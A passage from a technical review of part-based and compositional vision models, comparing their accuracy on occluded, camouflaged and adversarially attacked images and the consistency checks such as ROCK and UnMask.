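| Bus model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Occluder model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without the occluder, multiplying the values in each row gives the car a score of 0.00000056 and the bus 0.000001, so the network chooses the bus, although the wheel and the window both favour the car. With the occluder, the value at each leafy position becomes 0.05 for both classes. The car then scores 0.0014 and the bus 0.000025, so the network chooses the car, whose score is 56 times as high. The choice now depends only on the visible positions.

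The replacement layers need extra training goals to provide this protection. Besides the usual reward for a correct label, training includes two terms that reward the parts and the spatial models for describing the features accurately. When Kortylewski and colleagues removed both terms, mean accuracy on artificially occluded vehicles fell from 94.1% to 84.4%, close to the 83.4% of an ordinary network. Trained only to produce correct labels, the parts model became better at telling whole vehicles apart but lost most of its tolerance of occlusion.

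### Accuracy on partly hidden vehicles

The longer account tests the networks on real photographs of vehicles behind other objects. The table compares ResNeXt, an ordinary convolutional network, with a compositional network built on it. In the first pair of results, both networks trained only on images of unobstructed vehicles. In the second pair, they also trained on copies of those images with objects and patches pasted over them.

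| Share of vehicle hidden | Test images | Ordinary, whole vehicles | Compositional, whole vehicles | Ordinary, with pasted occluders | Compositional, with pasted occluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,036 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 20–40% | 768 | 92.9% | 94.8% | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| 40–60% | 306 | 87.6% | 93.5% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| 60–80% | 73 | 73.9% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 91.8% |

The compositional network was about 18 percentage points better at the heaviest level of occlusion when both networks were trained only on whole vehicles. Its lead shrank to less than 3 points, or two photographs out of 73, when both were also trained on pasted occluders. The design's main benefit is therefore that it tolerates occlusion without being trained on it. This is useful in a defence because an intruder can choose an obstruction that the defender did not think to include in training.

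The approach did less well on a wider range of objects. In a test with 100 ImageNet categories and artificial occluders, the compositional network correctly identified 16.0% of the most heavily occluded images, compared with 10.5% for a ResNeXt trained on images with patches cut out. It was slightly worse on unobstructed images, at 94.2% compared with 97.1%. Kortylewski and colleagues expect better models of articulated objects, such as animals, to improve the results. People present the same difficulty, because four spatial models can cover the common views of a rigid car but not the many positions of a human body.

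A compositional network can also map where it has inferred an occluder, by comparing how well the occluder model and the object model fit at each position. An operator could use this map to check whether the inferred occluder is a real object, such as a box, or just a part of the image that did not match the network's classification. However, networks with more powerful features classified partly hidden objects better but located the occluders less accurately. Kortylewski and colleagues suggest that such features change little when something covers the object, which helps classification but makes the occluder harder to detect.

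The comparisons with ordinary networks are also dated. Kassaw and Luzi (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, note that researchers often test methods for handling occlusion against early deep learning models, and rarely against each other. Their tests include transformers and human volunteers. They found that models fall furthest behind people when an object is visible only through gaps in something, such as a fence or leaves, and that convolutional networks have the most trouble. A man behind a fir tree is visible in this way, in many small pieces.

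### Detecting the object without relying on its surroundings

The classification tests use cropped photographs with the vehicle in the middle, so the networks did not have to find it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets*, began with Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that first proposes regions of the image and then labels each one. When something hides most of a vehicle, the proposed region tends to cover only the visible piece, so the compositional model looks for the wheels and windows in the wrong places. Giving Faster R-CNN a compositional classifier lowered its mean score over all levels of occlusion from 66.5 to 60.0.

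One method locates a partly hidden object by having its visible parts vote for the object's centre and for two opposite corners of its bounding box. A car's front wheel, for instance, indicates roughly where the rear bumper should be, even if a hedge hides the bumper.

The second problem was context. Aeroplanes in training photographs usually have blue sky around them, so a model learns to treat sky as part of an aeroplane. This does little harm when the whole aircraft is in view. But a heavily occluded object has a low score, and to detect it the system must lower its threshold, at which point an empty patch of sky may score high enough to count as an aeroplane. Wang, Sun and their co-authors therefore separated the two sources of evidence and gave each a weight:

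$$p(f_i) = \omega \, p_{\text{context}}(f_i) + (1-\omega)\, p_{\text{object}}(f_i)$$

The surroundings count as much as the object at $\omega = 0.5$ and not at all at $\omega = 0$. The table gives average precision when 60–80% of the vehicle is hidden. In the simulated images, occluders also cover 40–60% of the area around the vehicle.

| | Simulated occlusion | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 27.0 | 24.6 |
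| Faster R-CNN, trained with patches cut out | 37.5 | 33.3 |
| Compositional, $\omega = 0.5$ | 59.8 | 40.4 |
| Compositional, $\omega = 0.2$ | 68.2 | 59.6 |
| Compositional, $\omega = 0$ | 66.8 | 54.4 |

Some context helps, but too much removes much of the benefit of using parts. A Faster R-CNN trained on vehicles with other objects pasted over them scored 45.6 on the real photographs, which is better than the compositional detector with equal weights but well below the same detector with the context weight set to 0.2.

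Every test image contained a vehicle, and only the most confident box in each image counted, so these scores do not measure false alarms on empty roads.

### How often detectors miss partly hidden people

Research on pedestrians is closer to the problem of the Marines, but its results are hard to compare. *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (2022) reports claimed detection rates of roughly 65–75% for leading detectors at the time on partially and heavily occluded pedestrians. But datasets define "heavily" differently. According to *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022), one benchmark uses the term when 35–75% of the person is hidden, while others have annotators choose labels such as "visible" or "semi-occluded". Most benchmarks also ignore self-occlusion, as when a person's torso hides an arm.

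In a simulated scene the measurement is simple. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow instructions, compares the visible area of an object with its area in the same scene without the obstruction:

$$S_{\text{occ}} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{visible}}}{A_{\text{full}}}$$

If 200 of a cup's 1,000 pixels remain visible, the score is 0.8 because 80% of it is hidden. An ordinary street photograph doesn't show what is behind the obstruction, so the 2022 classification method estimates the hidden area of a person by locating points such as the shoulders and knees, checking which parts are visible, and estimating how much of the body's surface the camera can see. A score based on area gives equal areas equal weight, although a visible face may be better evidence of a person than the same area of coat.

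### Predicting the hidden outline

When a hedge hides the middle of a car, people see one car continuing behind the hedge rather than two fragments. Psychologists call this amodal completion. In computer vision, amodal segmentation is the task of outlining a whole object, including its hidden part. The predicted outline can help test an explanation of what is visible. Suppose a camera image shows feet under a box one metre high. The outline of a standing adult would extend above the box. If no one is visible there, the person must be crouching, or the feet may be empty shoes.

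Compositional models can infer the hidden part of an object's outline without training on examples of completed outlines. *Amodal Segmentation through Out-of-Task and Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a Bayesian Model* (2020) trained one on unobstructed objects, using only class labels and bounding boxes. The model learned the usual shape of each class and used it to extend the outline behind an occluder. When the occluder was large, the model did better than methods trained on the full outlines of partly hidden objects.

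More recent methods use image generators, which have learned what objects look like from very large collections of pictures. *HiScene* (2025) compares several methods on a set of 2,500 photographs with 13,000 outlines. It scores each by the area that the predicted and reference outlines share, as a percentage of the total area they cover together. Segment Anything, which mainly follows visible edges, scored 60.3. Pix2gestalt, which generates the missing part of the object, scored 82.6, and HiScene's own method scored 83.8. But each program was given an outline of the visible part of the object, whereas a security system would first have to find the object.

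A program can also score well without recovering what is really there. *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (2026) notes that a hidden region often has several plausible completions, which makes the results hard to grade. Two feet under a box could belong to a soldier holding a rifle or a child holding a toy, and a generator would draw one of them, perhaps in convincing detail.

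### When the boundary itself is faint

Explaining away works best when the system can tell the object from whatever covers it, and camouflage makes this harder. The occluder models in a compositional network learn from natural images, so a coat with a leaf pattern may fit one of them better than it fits the model of a person. The network would then treat a visible torso as hidden and ignore it. Biederman's volunteers had related trouble recognising drawings when he erased the folds between the components.

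Camouflaged object detection, a separate line of research, tries to outline objects that blend into their background. It offers ways to find an object's visible pieces before a system reasons about how they fit together. *LAD-COD* (2026), which presents one such detector, cites methods that search for weak edges, compare textures, view the image at several magnifications and use depth.

Another approach uses knowledge of what might be present to guide the search for its edges. Many systems first outline a region and then use a vision-language model, which relates images to text, to name it. *Open-Vocabulary Camouflaged Object Segmentation with Cascaded Vision Language Models* (2025) identifies two weaknesses in this method. General outlining software is designed for clear boundaries and misses faint ones, and vision-language models are trained on full images but here must name small cropped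 regions. The paper's system uses features from the vision-language model to show Segment Anything, an outlining model, where the object is likely to be. The paper reports more accurate outlines than earlier methods.

Such guidance could also make false alarms more likely, because a system guided to look for a person in the bushes may outline one who isn't there. If every training image contains a hidden object, the system never has to learn when to report nothing. *CFCamo* (2026) addresses this with a framework that lets the detector either outline an object or abstain. A security camera needs to be able to abstain because most of the scenes it records contain no hidden person.

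Vision-language models also have trouble with camouflage when they work alone. *ChromouVQA* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested them on images like the dotted plates opticians use to check colour vision, where a figure differs from its background mainly in colour. The tasks included naming, counting and comparing the figures, and the models struggled to separate the figures from the background. Training a model to match each camouflaged image with a plain silhouette of the same figure improved its recovery of the overall shape. This suggests that the images contained enough information but the models had lacked practice at grouping the dots.

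*Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 1,365 images made by layering objects over one another, with questions about what is hidden, because researchers had hardly tested how models that combine images and language handle occlusion. Both benchmarks date from 2025, and these models have improved quickly since then, so their results may underestimate what the best current models can do.

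### What structure cannot recover

Knowledge of how parts fit together lets a system combine cues that would be too weak separately. Suppose a camera picks up five faint signs of a person, such as a possible elbow and a possible shoe, in positions that fit a single body. If the signs are independent and each multiplies the odds that a person is present by 3, those odds rise from 1:99 to 243:99, a probability of 71%. If all five come from the same blurred patch, they may provide little more evidence than a single sign, which would raise the probability to only about 3%.

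Completing the hidden parts adds no evidence. Suppose a system infers a torso from the feet and hand in the first example, draws it, and passes the picture to a second model. If the second model recognises the drawn torso and multiplies the odds by another 20, the probability rises from 86% to 99%, but only because the system has counted the feet and hand twice.

If two Marines crouch under a box that reaches the ground, every missing part has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 1% however detailed the system's model of anatomy is. Raising that probability requires another observation, such as the box moving across the road.

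## Training a classifier to recognise parts, and how well it resists attack

An adversarial patch covers part of an object, as a hedge might, but an attacker chooses its position and pattern to cause as many errors as possible. Compositional networks ignore any region that looks more like an occluder than like the object, so they might resist patches as well as hedges. Researchers tested this idea in 2020. Others then trained classifiers on outlines of named parts and attacked them with faint noise spread over the whole image. The main studies appeared between 2020 and 2024 and mostly used older networks, so they show how the idea developed rather than what a current system could achieve.

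### Compositional networks against adversarial patches

In *Robustness Out of the Box* (2020), Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues attacked three classifiers: an ordinary VGG16 (an early convolutional network), a VGG16 adversarially trained on images with patches, and a compositional network built on VGG16 features and trained without patches. They used two black-box attacks, which query a classifier repeatedly and adjust the patch according to its outputs. Texture PatchAttack uses ready-made textures, while Sparse-RS changes the patch pixel by pixel.

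The table shows the results on PASCAL3D+, a set of object photographs. The success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. The patches cover at most 10% of the image, whether there is one large patch or four small ones.

| | Accuracy without a patch | Success of one texture patch | Success of four texture patches | Success of one Sparse-RS patch |
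|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 98.8% | 91.6% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| VGG16, adversarially trained | 96.0% | 34.2% | 79.5% | 75.4% |
| Compositional network | 98.2% | 7.8% | 24.9% | 18.0% |

The compositional network did much better than adversarial training and lost almost no accuracy on unaltered images. Its protection weakened as the attacks became more severe. Attacks using eight small patches succeeded 49.2% of the time, and those using patches that covered half the image succeeded 71.8% of the time. The comparison favours the compositional network somewhat, because the adversarial training used a weaker attack than the tests. Training against the stronger attacks would have taken too much computing time.

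German traffic signs, many of which differ only in their digits, were harder. The compositional network identified only 61.7% of the unaltered signs, compared with 95.2% for VGG16. Cosgrove and colleagues raised this to 93.0% by training the features to be more specific to each sign and by letting an ordinary network decide whenever it was at least 95% confident. But the success rate of the Sparse-RS attack then rose from 43.9% to 75.8%, close to the 79.4% for the adversarially trained VGG16. An attacker who makes the ordinary network confidently wrong does not need to fool the compositional one.

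Better patch detection would not prevent some of the failures on traffic signs. In these cases, the network found the patch and ignored it, but the patch covered the part that distinguished one sign from another, so the network mistook the sign for a similar one. Cosgrove and colleagues suggest that a system could answer "uncertain" when something covers much of the object, and then rely on other sensors or act more cautiously.

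Neither attack used the network's internal values, so the results don't show how well the network would resist a white-box attacker who designed a patch to pass as part of the object rather than as an occluder.

### A classifier that sees only the parts

A patch leaves most of the image unchanged, so a network can ignore the patch and use the rest. Faint noise can alter every pixel, leaving no clean region to use, so a system that resists it has to recognise the parts correctly even when the noise affects all of them.

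*Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues, 2023) divides the task between two networks. A segmenter labels every pixel as background or as a particular part, such as a bird's head. A very small classifier then identifies the object from this map of parts alone. If the classifier also received the image, an attacker might be able to influence it directly and bypass the segmenter. When Sitawarin and colleagues gave the classifier the image as well, accuracy on clean images fell and accuracy under attack did not improve.

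They concentrated on two versions of the small classifier. The downsampled version reduces the map to a 4 × 4 grid that records roughly how much of each part lies in each cell. The bounding-box version reduces each part to five numbers: a confidence score, two coordinates for its centre, and two measures of its spread, which stand for height and width. Both versions have about 27 million adjustable values, only slightly more than ResNet-50, the ordinary network used for comparison.

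The two networks train together on a combined loss:

$$L = (1-c)\,L_{\text{class}} + c\,L_{\text{parts}}$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ penalises a wrong name for the object, and $L_{\text{parts}}$ penalises wrong part labels, averaged over the pixels. The weight $c$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a model correctly names a dog, with a class loss of 0.1, but labels its head as a foot, with a part loss of 1.1. With $c = 0.5$ the combined loss is 0.6, so training continues to correct the head's label. An ordinary classifier would have a loss of 0.1, so training would change it little.

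For adversarial training, the program first finds an altered image $x^*$ that makes the class loss as large as possible within the budget $\epsilon$. It then computes both losses on that image:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = (1-c)\,L_{\text{class}}(x^*) + c\,L_{\text{parts}}(x^*)$$

The model therefore learns both to name the attacked dog and to find its head, body, feet and tail under the noise. Without this training, both versions of the part model scored about 95% on clean images, but under attack at 8/255 they scored 0.0%, the same as ResNet-50, so part labels alone gave no protection at that budget.

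### Two ways to compare the same models

The main tests used Part-ImageNet, a set of about 24,000 photographs in 11 broad classes such as "quadruped" and "reptile". Sitawarin and colleagues trained some models with PGD and others with TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between clean and adversarial accuracy. TRADES adds a penalty when a model's output changes under attack. For an ordinary classifier, the loss is

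$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L_{\text{class}}(x) + \beta \cdot D\big(f(x), f(x^*)\big)$$

where $f(x)$ and $f(x^*)$ are the model's outputs for the clean and attacked images, and $D$ measures how much they differ. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance. A small $\beta$ favours clean accuracy, and a larger one usually gives up some of it for resistance to attack. The part model adds its part loss to the same formula.

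The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, attacked | Bounding-box part model, clean | Bounding-box part model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 0.1 | 90.6% | 7.7% | 90.8% | 24.1% |
| TRADES, β = 0.5 | 85.7% | 27.1% | 87.8% | 35.3% |
| TRADES, β = 1.0 | 83.4% | 31.2% | 85.3% | 39.0% |
| PGD | 74.7% | 37.7% | 86.5% | 39.2% |

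The part model offers a better range of balances between clean and adversarial accuracy than the baseline, but the choice of models to compare affects which kind of accuracy shows the gain. Sitawarin and colleagues chose PGD-trained models with similar adversarial accuracy, so the part model's gain is mostly in clean accuracy, which rises by 11.8 percentage points, while adversarial accuracy rises by 1.5. For TRADES at β = 0.1, they chose models with similar clean accuracy, and the part model's adversarial accuracy is 16.4 points higher.

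The size of the gain therefore depends on the clean accuracy at which the models are compared. At about 85.5%, for example, the part model is 12 points more accurate under attack. The 16-point gain occurs where ResNet-50 has lost nearly all its resistance. Even the best part model in the table misclassifies six out of ten attacked images.

A successful attack can make the parts fail together rather than independently. In the examples that Sitawarin and colleagues show, it usually leaves the outlines of the parts intact but changes the labels over most of the object to those of another class, so that the parts of a dog become parts of a bird, for example. This can happen when one segmenter labels all the parts.

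Sitawarin and colleagues tested whether the resistance was real. A model can seem robust because its design hides the gradient, which an attacker uses to find small pixel changes that raise the loss. Their model has no step that would block the gradient, and its accuracy fell below 2% when they increased the budget to 32/255, as it should if the attack is working. They also designed attacks that first corrupted the map of parts and then targeted the class label. Some of these were slightly stronger than ordinary PGD, but none was as strong as AutoAttack.

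### Scoring the links between parts

The small classifier in Sitawarin and colleagues' model learns for itself how to use the parts. ROCK, short for "recognizing object by components with human prior knowledge", uses linkage rules written by people. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, based it on Biederman's theory and designed it to work in three steps:

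1. A segmentation network divides the image into a 28 × 28 grid and estimates the probability of each part at each location. For each category, the program marks the most likely part of that category, or marks background if the background is at least as likely as all the category's parts together.
2. For each part, the program keeps the largest connected region and discards the smaller ones as probable mistakes.
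3. The program checks which regions touch and compares these links with the rules for the category. A bird's head should touch its torso, for instance. The category with the highest score becomes the answer.

The score for category $c$ is

$$S_c = \frac{\sum_r N_r \, m_r \, P_r}{\sum_r N_r}$$

where $m_r$ is 1 if the image satisfies rule $r$ and 0 if it doesn't. $P_r$ is the confidence in the rule, found by adding up the part probabilities over both regions. $N_r$ is the number of times that link appears in the training images, so that common links count for more than rare ones.

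Take a bird with two rules, one linking the head to the torso and the other linking a wing to the torso. Suppose that the first link appears 800 times in the training images and the second 200 times. In a new photograph, the head covers 10 locations with a probability of 0.9 at each, which adds up to 9. The torso covers 30 locations at 0.8, for a total of 24, and the wing covers 20 at 0.6, for a total of 12. The confidence is then 9 + 24 = 33 for the head–torso rule and 24 + 12 = 36 for the wing–torso rule. If both pairs touch, the bird's score is

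$$S_{\text{bird}} = \frac{800 \times 33 + 200 \times 36}{800 + 200} = 33.6$$

If an attack opens a gap between the wing and the torso, the bird score falls to 26.4. If it separates the head from the torso instead, the bird score falls to 7.2. If the same image scores 20 as an aeroplane, ROCK still answers "bird" in the first case but answers "aeroplane" in the second.

Broken links and links that the camera can't see both add nothing to the score. ROCK therefore treats a head hidden behind a branch the same as a head lying apart from its body, although only the second contradicts the description of a bird. It also always chooses the best-scoring category, and a decoy with the right parts in the right places would score well.

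### How ROCK performed under attack

ROCK's test for links gives a yes or no answer, so it has no gradient for an ordinary PGD attack to follow. Li, Wang and their co-authors therefore designed five adaptive attacks on the parts of the calculation that do have gradients. The table shows ROCK's accuracy under each attack on Pascal-Part-C, a set of 8,609 images of people, animals and vehicles in ten categories. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 80.7%.

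| Aim of the attack | Accuracy at 1/255 | Accuracy at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the correct part labels with any wrong ones | 35.5% | 9.4% |
| Make the parts match those in a different image | 36.5% | 8.8% |
| Make the parts look like background | 33.1% | 10.6% |
| Scatter the part labels at random, so that no region holds together | 29.0% | 8.6% |
| Lower the weighted score directly, leaving out the test for links | 28.2% | 8.7% |

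An ordinary classifier of similar size and design fell from 80.0% to 5.4% at 1/255 and to 0.0% at 2/255, so ROCK was clearly more robust at the smaller budget. AutoAttack reduced ROCK's accuracy further, to 23.3% at 1/255 and 5.7% at 2/255, the latter below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten categories. Both budgets are very small. Sitawarin and colleagues allowed changes four to eight times as large, though their models had adversarial training and these did not.

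ROCK's advantage was smaller when both kinds of model had adversarial training. Li and colleagues tried four training methods on two datasets. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, ROCK scored 1.3 to 7.6 points higher than the similar-sized ordinary model. With the strongest methods, it scored about 32% on Pascal-Part-C, compared with about 25% for the ordinary model. With plain PGD training and a smaller budget of 4/255, one of the ordinary models scored slightly higher than ROCK.

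ROCK also improved robustness when Li and colleagues built it on a small transformer instead of a convolutional network. Accuracy on Pascal-Part-C under attack at 1/255 rose from 15.8% to 27.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 89.4%.

### Whether the linkage test only obstructs the attack

The most serious objection to ROCK is that a step without a gradient could make it look more robust than it is. Li and colleagues, two of whom helped design ROCK, raise this objection in the PartImageNet++ paper. Many published defences had appeared strong for the same reason until someone found a way around the step.

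Li, Wang and colleagues removed ROCK's components one at a time and attacked each resulting version on Pascal-Part-C.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 1/255 | Accuracy at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 80.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Labels each location with a whole object | 82.2% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| Labels each location with a part | 84.8% | 19.4% | 1.7% |
| Parts and linkage rules, equally weighted | 81.1% | 27.5% | 8.1% |
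| Parts and weighted linkage rules (ROCK) | 80.7% | 28.2% | 8.6% |

Dividing the object into parts adds 5 points at 1/255, and the linkage rules add another 8. But the rules also remove the gradient, so the objection applies to that 8-point gain in particular. The 14-point gain from the ordinary classifier to the model that labels parts does not depend on the rules.

Attacks that need no gradient are one way to check. SPSA and NES estimate the effect of changing an image by querying the model with many slightly different versions of it, and RayS uses only the class the model predicts. The results below are also for Pascal-Part-C.

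| Attack and budget | Ordinary classifier | ROCK |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA, 8/255 | 10.8% | 52.3% |
| NES, 8/255 | 11.3% | 51.3% |
| RayS, 4/255 | 12.2% | 22.5% |

ROCK kept its lead in all three tests, which suggests that it does more than block the gradient. These attacks also did much less damage to ROCK than the adaptive ones, which reduced its accuracy to 8.6% with a quarter of the budget of SPSA. If a hidden gradient had been protecting the model, attacks that avoid gradients should have done more damage than attacks that rely on them.

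However, a weak attack can fail for other reasons. SPSA and NES measure the effect of very small changes, which rarely separate two regions, so they may also get little information about the linkage test. RayS doesn't depend on the score, and ROCK's lead against it is only 10 points. Some of ROCK's advantage is probably real, but the tests don't show how much of it a better adaptive attack would remove.

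### Part labels for all of ImageNet

ROCK and the models built by Sitawarin and colleagues learned from tens of thousands of images at most. PartImageNet++ provides outlines of parts for 100 images in each of 1,000 categories, which made it possible to try the idea on the full ImageNet collection of about 1.3 million training images. Li and colleagues trained a segmentation network on these hand-drawn outlines and used it to predict outlines for the remaining images. Because the category of every training image was known, the program could discard impossible predictions, such as a bird's head on a cat.

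Their own model, the Multi-scale Part-supervised Model (MPM), uses parts only during training. It is a ResNet-50 with small extra branches that predict the parts from the network's internal features at three levels of detail. Errors in these predictions adjust the main network as well as the branches. The designers remove the branches after training, which leaves an ordinary classifier that needs no extra computation to run but has learned features useful for finding parts. MPM has no linkage test and no other step that would block a gradient.

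Li and colleagues compared it with an ordinary ResNet-50 given the same adversarial training at 4/255. They also tested the two-stage design of Sitawarin and colleagues. The scores under attack are for AutoAttack.

| | Values needed to run it | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% |
| Two-stage part model | 60.9 million | 67.3% | 38.7% | 13.0% |
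| MPM | 25.6 million | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% |

MPM gains 1 point at each budget, or about 100 of the 10,000 test images. Its largest gain, from 21.6% to 24.3%, is against a type of attack it had not trained on, which limits the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. Part labels may therefore help more with unfamiliar attacks than with familiar ones.

The result for the two-stage model comes closest here to an independent test of the earlier work, although the testers were promoting a competing design. The model's advantage of more than 10 points on Part-ImageNet shrank to less than 1 point on ImageNet. One possible reason is that the Part-ImageNet classes were so broad. A label such as "quadruped" gives an ordinary network little information, so outlines of heads and tails add a lot. ImageNet's thousand labels are more specific and it has many more images, so an ordinary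 network may already learn from it much of what the outlines would add.

Li and colleagues considered MPM's results the best for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at the time. But the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models in Bunzel's later comparison averaged 46.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget, about 7.6 points higher than MPM. Network and training method therefore seem to matter more than part labels at this scale.

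### Parts, labels or architecture

A part-based model has a different structure from an ordinary one, receives more detailed labels, and may use the arrangement of the parts. Sitawarin and colleagues separated some of these influences by retraining their downsampled model on Part-ImageNet with less detailed labels. All the results below are for models trained with PGD and tested with AutoAttack at 8/255.

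| Model | Labels used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Class only | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Two-stage | Class only | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Two-stage | Class and outline of the whole object | 83.5% | 39.2% |
| Two-stage | Class and outlines of the parts | 85.6% | 39.4% |

The small gain in adversarial accuracy came with the new architecture, before the model received any part labels. Adding the labels raised clean accuracy by 8.7 points and left adversarial accuracy almost unchanged. The labels could still help as a defence, since a developer can adjust the training to give up some clean accuracy for more resistance. But the experiment covers only PGD training, so it doesn't show how much of the 16-point gain under TRADES came from the labels.

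About three-quarters of the improvement in clean accuracy required only an outline of the whole object. Much of the benefit may therefore come from teaching the model to separate the object from the background. On ImageNet, MPM trained with whole-object outlines did up to 2 points better than the ordinary ResNet-50 on clean images and against unfamiliar types of attack, but it scored 37.3% under attack at 4/255, compared with 38.1% for the ordinary network. With part outlines, it scored 39.1%. Dividing the object into parts therefore seems to help against this attack, though the gain depended on the design. When Li and colleagues used part labels at only one or two levels of detail, or removed the connections between levels, MPM also did worse under attack than the ordinary network.

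The evidence for the value of arrangement is weaker still. Sitawarin and colleagues reduced the 4 × 4 grid to a single cell, so that the classifier received the amount of each part but not its location. Neither clean nor adversarial accuracy fell. This may be because the part labels already include the class, so a model that has correctly labelled a bird's head can identify the bird without checking that the head joins a bird's torso. ROCK's linkage rules did improve its resistance, but the effect of that step is the hardest to measure.

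Labels also take more work than the architecture, because a developer can change the architecture once but needs more outlines for every new category. Both groups found ways to reduce this work. Sitawarin and colleagues used human outlines for only a tenth of their images, had a segmentation network predict the rest, and lost less than 1 percentage point of clean accuracy. When they instead replaced the outlines with a single point at the centre of each part, the bounding-box model scored 82.6% on clean images, still well ahead of ResNet-50, and 39.7% under attack. For 50 of its categories, ROCK kept part of its advantage with outlines for only ten images each, provided that it had full outlines for the other 75 categories.

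### Tests with people, changed textures and detection

These experiments used digitally altered photographs, and most required a classifier to name the object. None used printed patches or physical disguises. Still, a few of the tests come closer than the others to the problem of finding a hidden person.

One of them uses Cityscapes, a set of street scenes photographed from a car. Sitawarin and colleagues cut out individual people and vehicles and trained models to tell people from vehicles. When both models were trained with TRADES and had similar clean accuracy of about 97%, the bounding-box part model scored 63.0% under attack at 8/255, and ResNet-50 scored 52.5%. The parts of a person were the head, torso, arms and legs, which a security system might also use. But every image contained a person or a vehicle, so the models never had to recognise an empty street. Sitawarin and colleagues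 also left out any object with fewer than 1,000 labelled pixels, which would exclude many distant or mostly hidden people.

The test most like camouflage changed the object's surface but kept its shape. Li, Wang and their co-authors gave photographs of people the texture of a dog, then made each model choose between "person" and "dog". ResNet-50 chose "person" for 22.8% of the images and ROCK for 45.9%. Knowledge of parts doubled the number of correct answers, but ROCK still did worse than random guessing. Sitawarin and colleagues found a smaller improvement in accuracy on their texture test, from 40.6% to 45.7%, and an improvement from 58.6% to 65.1% when they placed objects against backgrounds typical of a different class. None of these models had adversarial training.

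Only MPM was also tested on detection, where the system has to find the object as well as identify it. Li and colleagues used its network as the starting point for a Faster R-CNN detector, then gave the detector further adversarial training. On clean images from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, its average precision was 30.3, compared with 29.9 for a detector that started from the ordinary ResNet-50, trained without part labels. An attack on the object labels roughly halved both scores, to 14.8 and 14.5.

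## Checking a detection against its parts and its surroundings

Instead of replacing an existing model with a classifier trained on parts, a developer can keep the model and add a consistency check after it. If the model detects a bird, the check tests whether the image contains a beak and wings, or whether a bird is plausible among the other objects in the scene. Most research on these checks aims to detect digital noise, and only some of it applies to disguises and decoys.

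### Comparing the parts with the label

Freitas, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *UnMask*, added a part check to ordinary image classifiers. It uses a second network, trained on hand-drawn outlines, that finds 44 kinds of part. The check works in four steps:

1. The ordinary classifier names the object.
2. The part network lists the parts it finds in the same image.
3. A program compares this list with the parts that the named class should have, and flags the image as attacked if they overlap too little.
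4. For a flagged image, the program replaces the label with the class whose parts match best.

The measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity. If $A$ is the set of parts found and $B$ the set expected, it is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the parts list for a bird is head, beak, wing, leg and tail, and an attack makes the classifier label a bicycle as a bird. The part network finds a wheel, a saddle and a handlebar. None of these is on the bird list, so the similarity is 0/8 and the program flags the image. If the bicycle list is wheel, saddle, handlebar and pedal, the similarity to a bicycle is 3/4, and the program corrects the label to bicycle.

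A partly hidden object can fail the same test. An unaltered photograph of a bird behind a branch might show only the tail, which gives a similarity of 1/5. Like ROCK's score, the measure does not distinguish hidden parts from absent ones. ROCK also considers whether the parts touch, but this measure does not, so a heap of bicycle parts would be accepted as a bicycle.

UnMask detected 96.75% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 9.66% of unaltered ones in a test with only three classes, which had few parts in common, and one class of object per image. The overlap between classes mattered more than their number. UnMask did better with five classes that shared 23.53% of their parts than with three that shared 50%. Freitas and colleagues suggest choosing classes with little overlap, since it is usually more important to tell a car from a person than a dog from a cat. A security system cannot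 always do this, because it may need to tell a person from a mannequin, which has the same parts.

The table shows each method's accuracy in the three-class test. The ordinary classifier is a ResNet-50. The momentum attack is a variant of PGD whose noise tends to transfer better between networks.

| | Ordinary classifier | Adversarially trained | UnMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98% | 96% | 94% |
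| PGD, 8/255 | 31% | 71% | 85% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 22% | 50% | 72% |
| Momentum attack, 8/255 | 0% | 22% | 82% |
| Momentum attack, 16/255 | 0% | 0% | 68% |

These results are for a grey-box attacker, who had full access to the classifier but did not know that the check existed. The part network was therefore tested only against noise computed for the classifier. The noise still did some damage, and Freitas and colleagues suggest that the momentum attack did more because it transfers better. An adaptive attacker would target both networks, making the bicycle's wheels look like wings as well as changing its label. Freitas and colleagues did not test such an attacker, so the 96.75% does not measure how well UnMask resists attackers who know about it.

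### Why most flags would be false alarms

Half of the images in UnMask's detection test were attacked. Real cameras record far fewer attacks, which makes each flag much less informative. If $a$ is the share of images attacked, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real attacks is

$$\frac{a\,d}{a\,d + (1-a)\,f}$$

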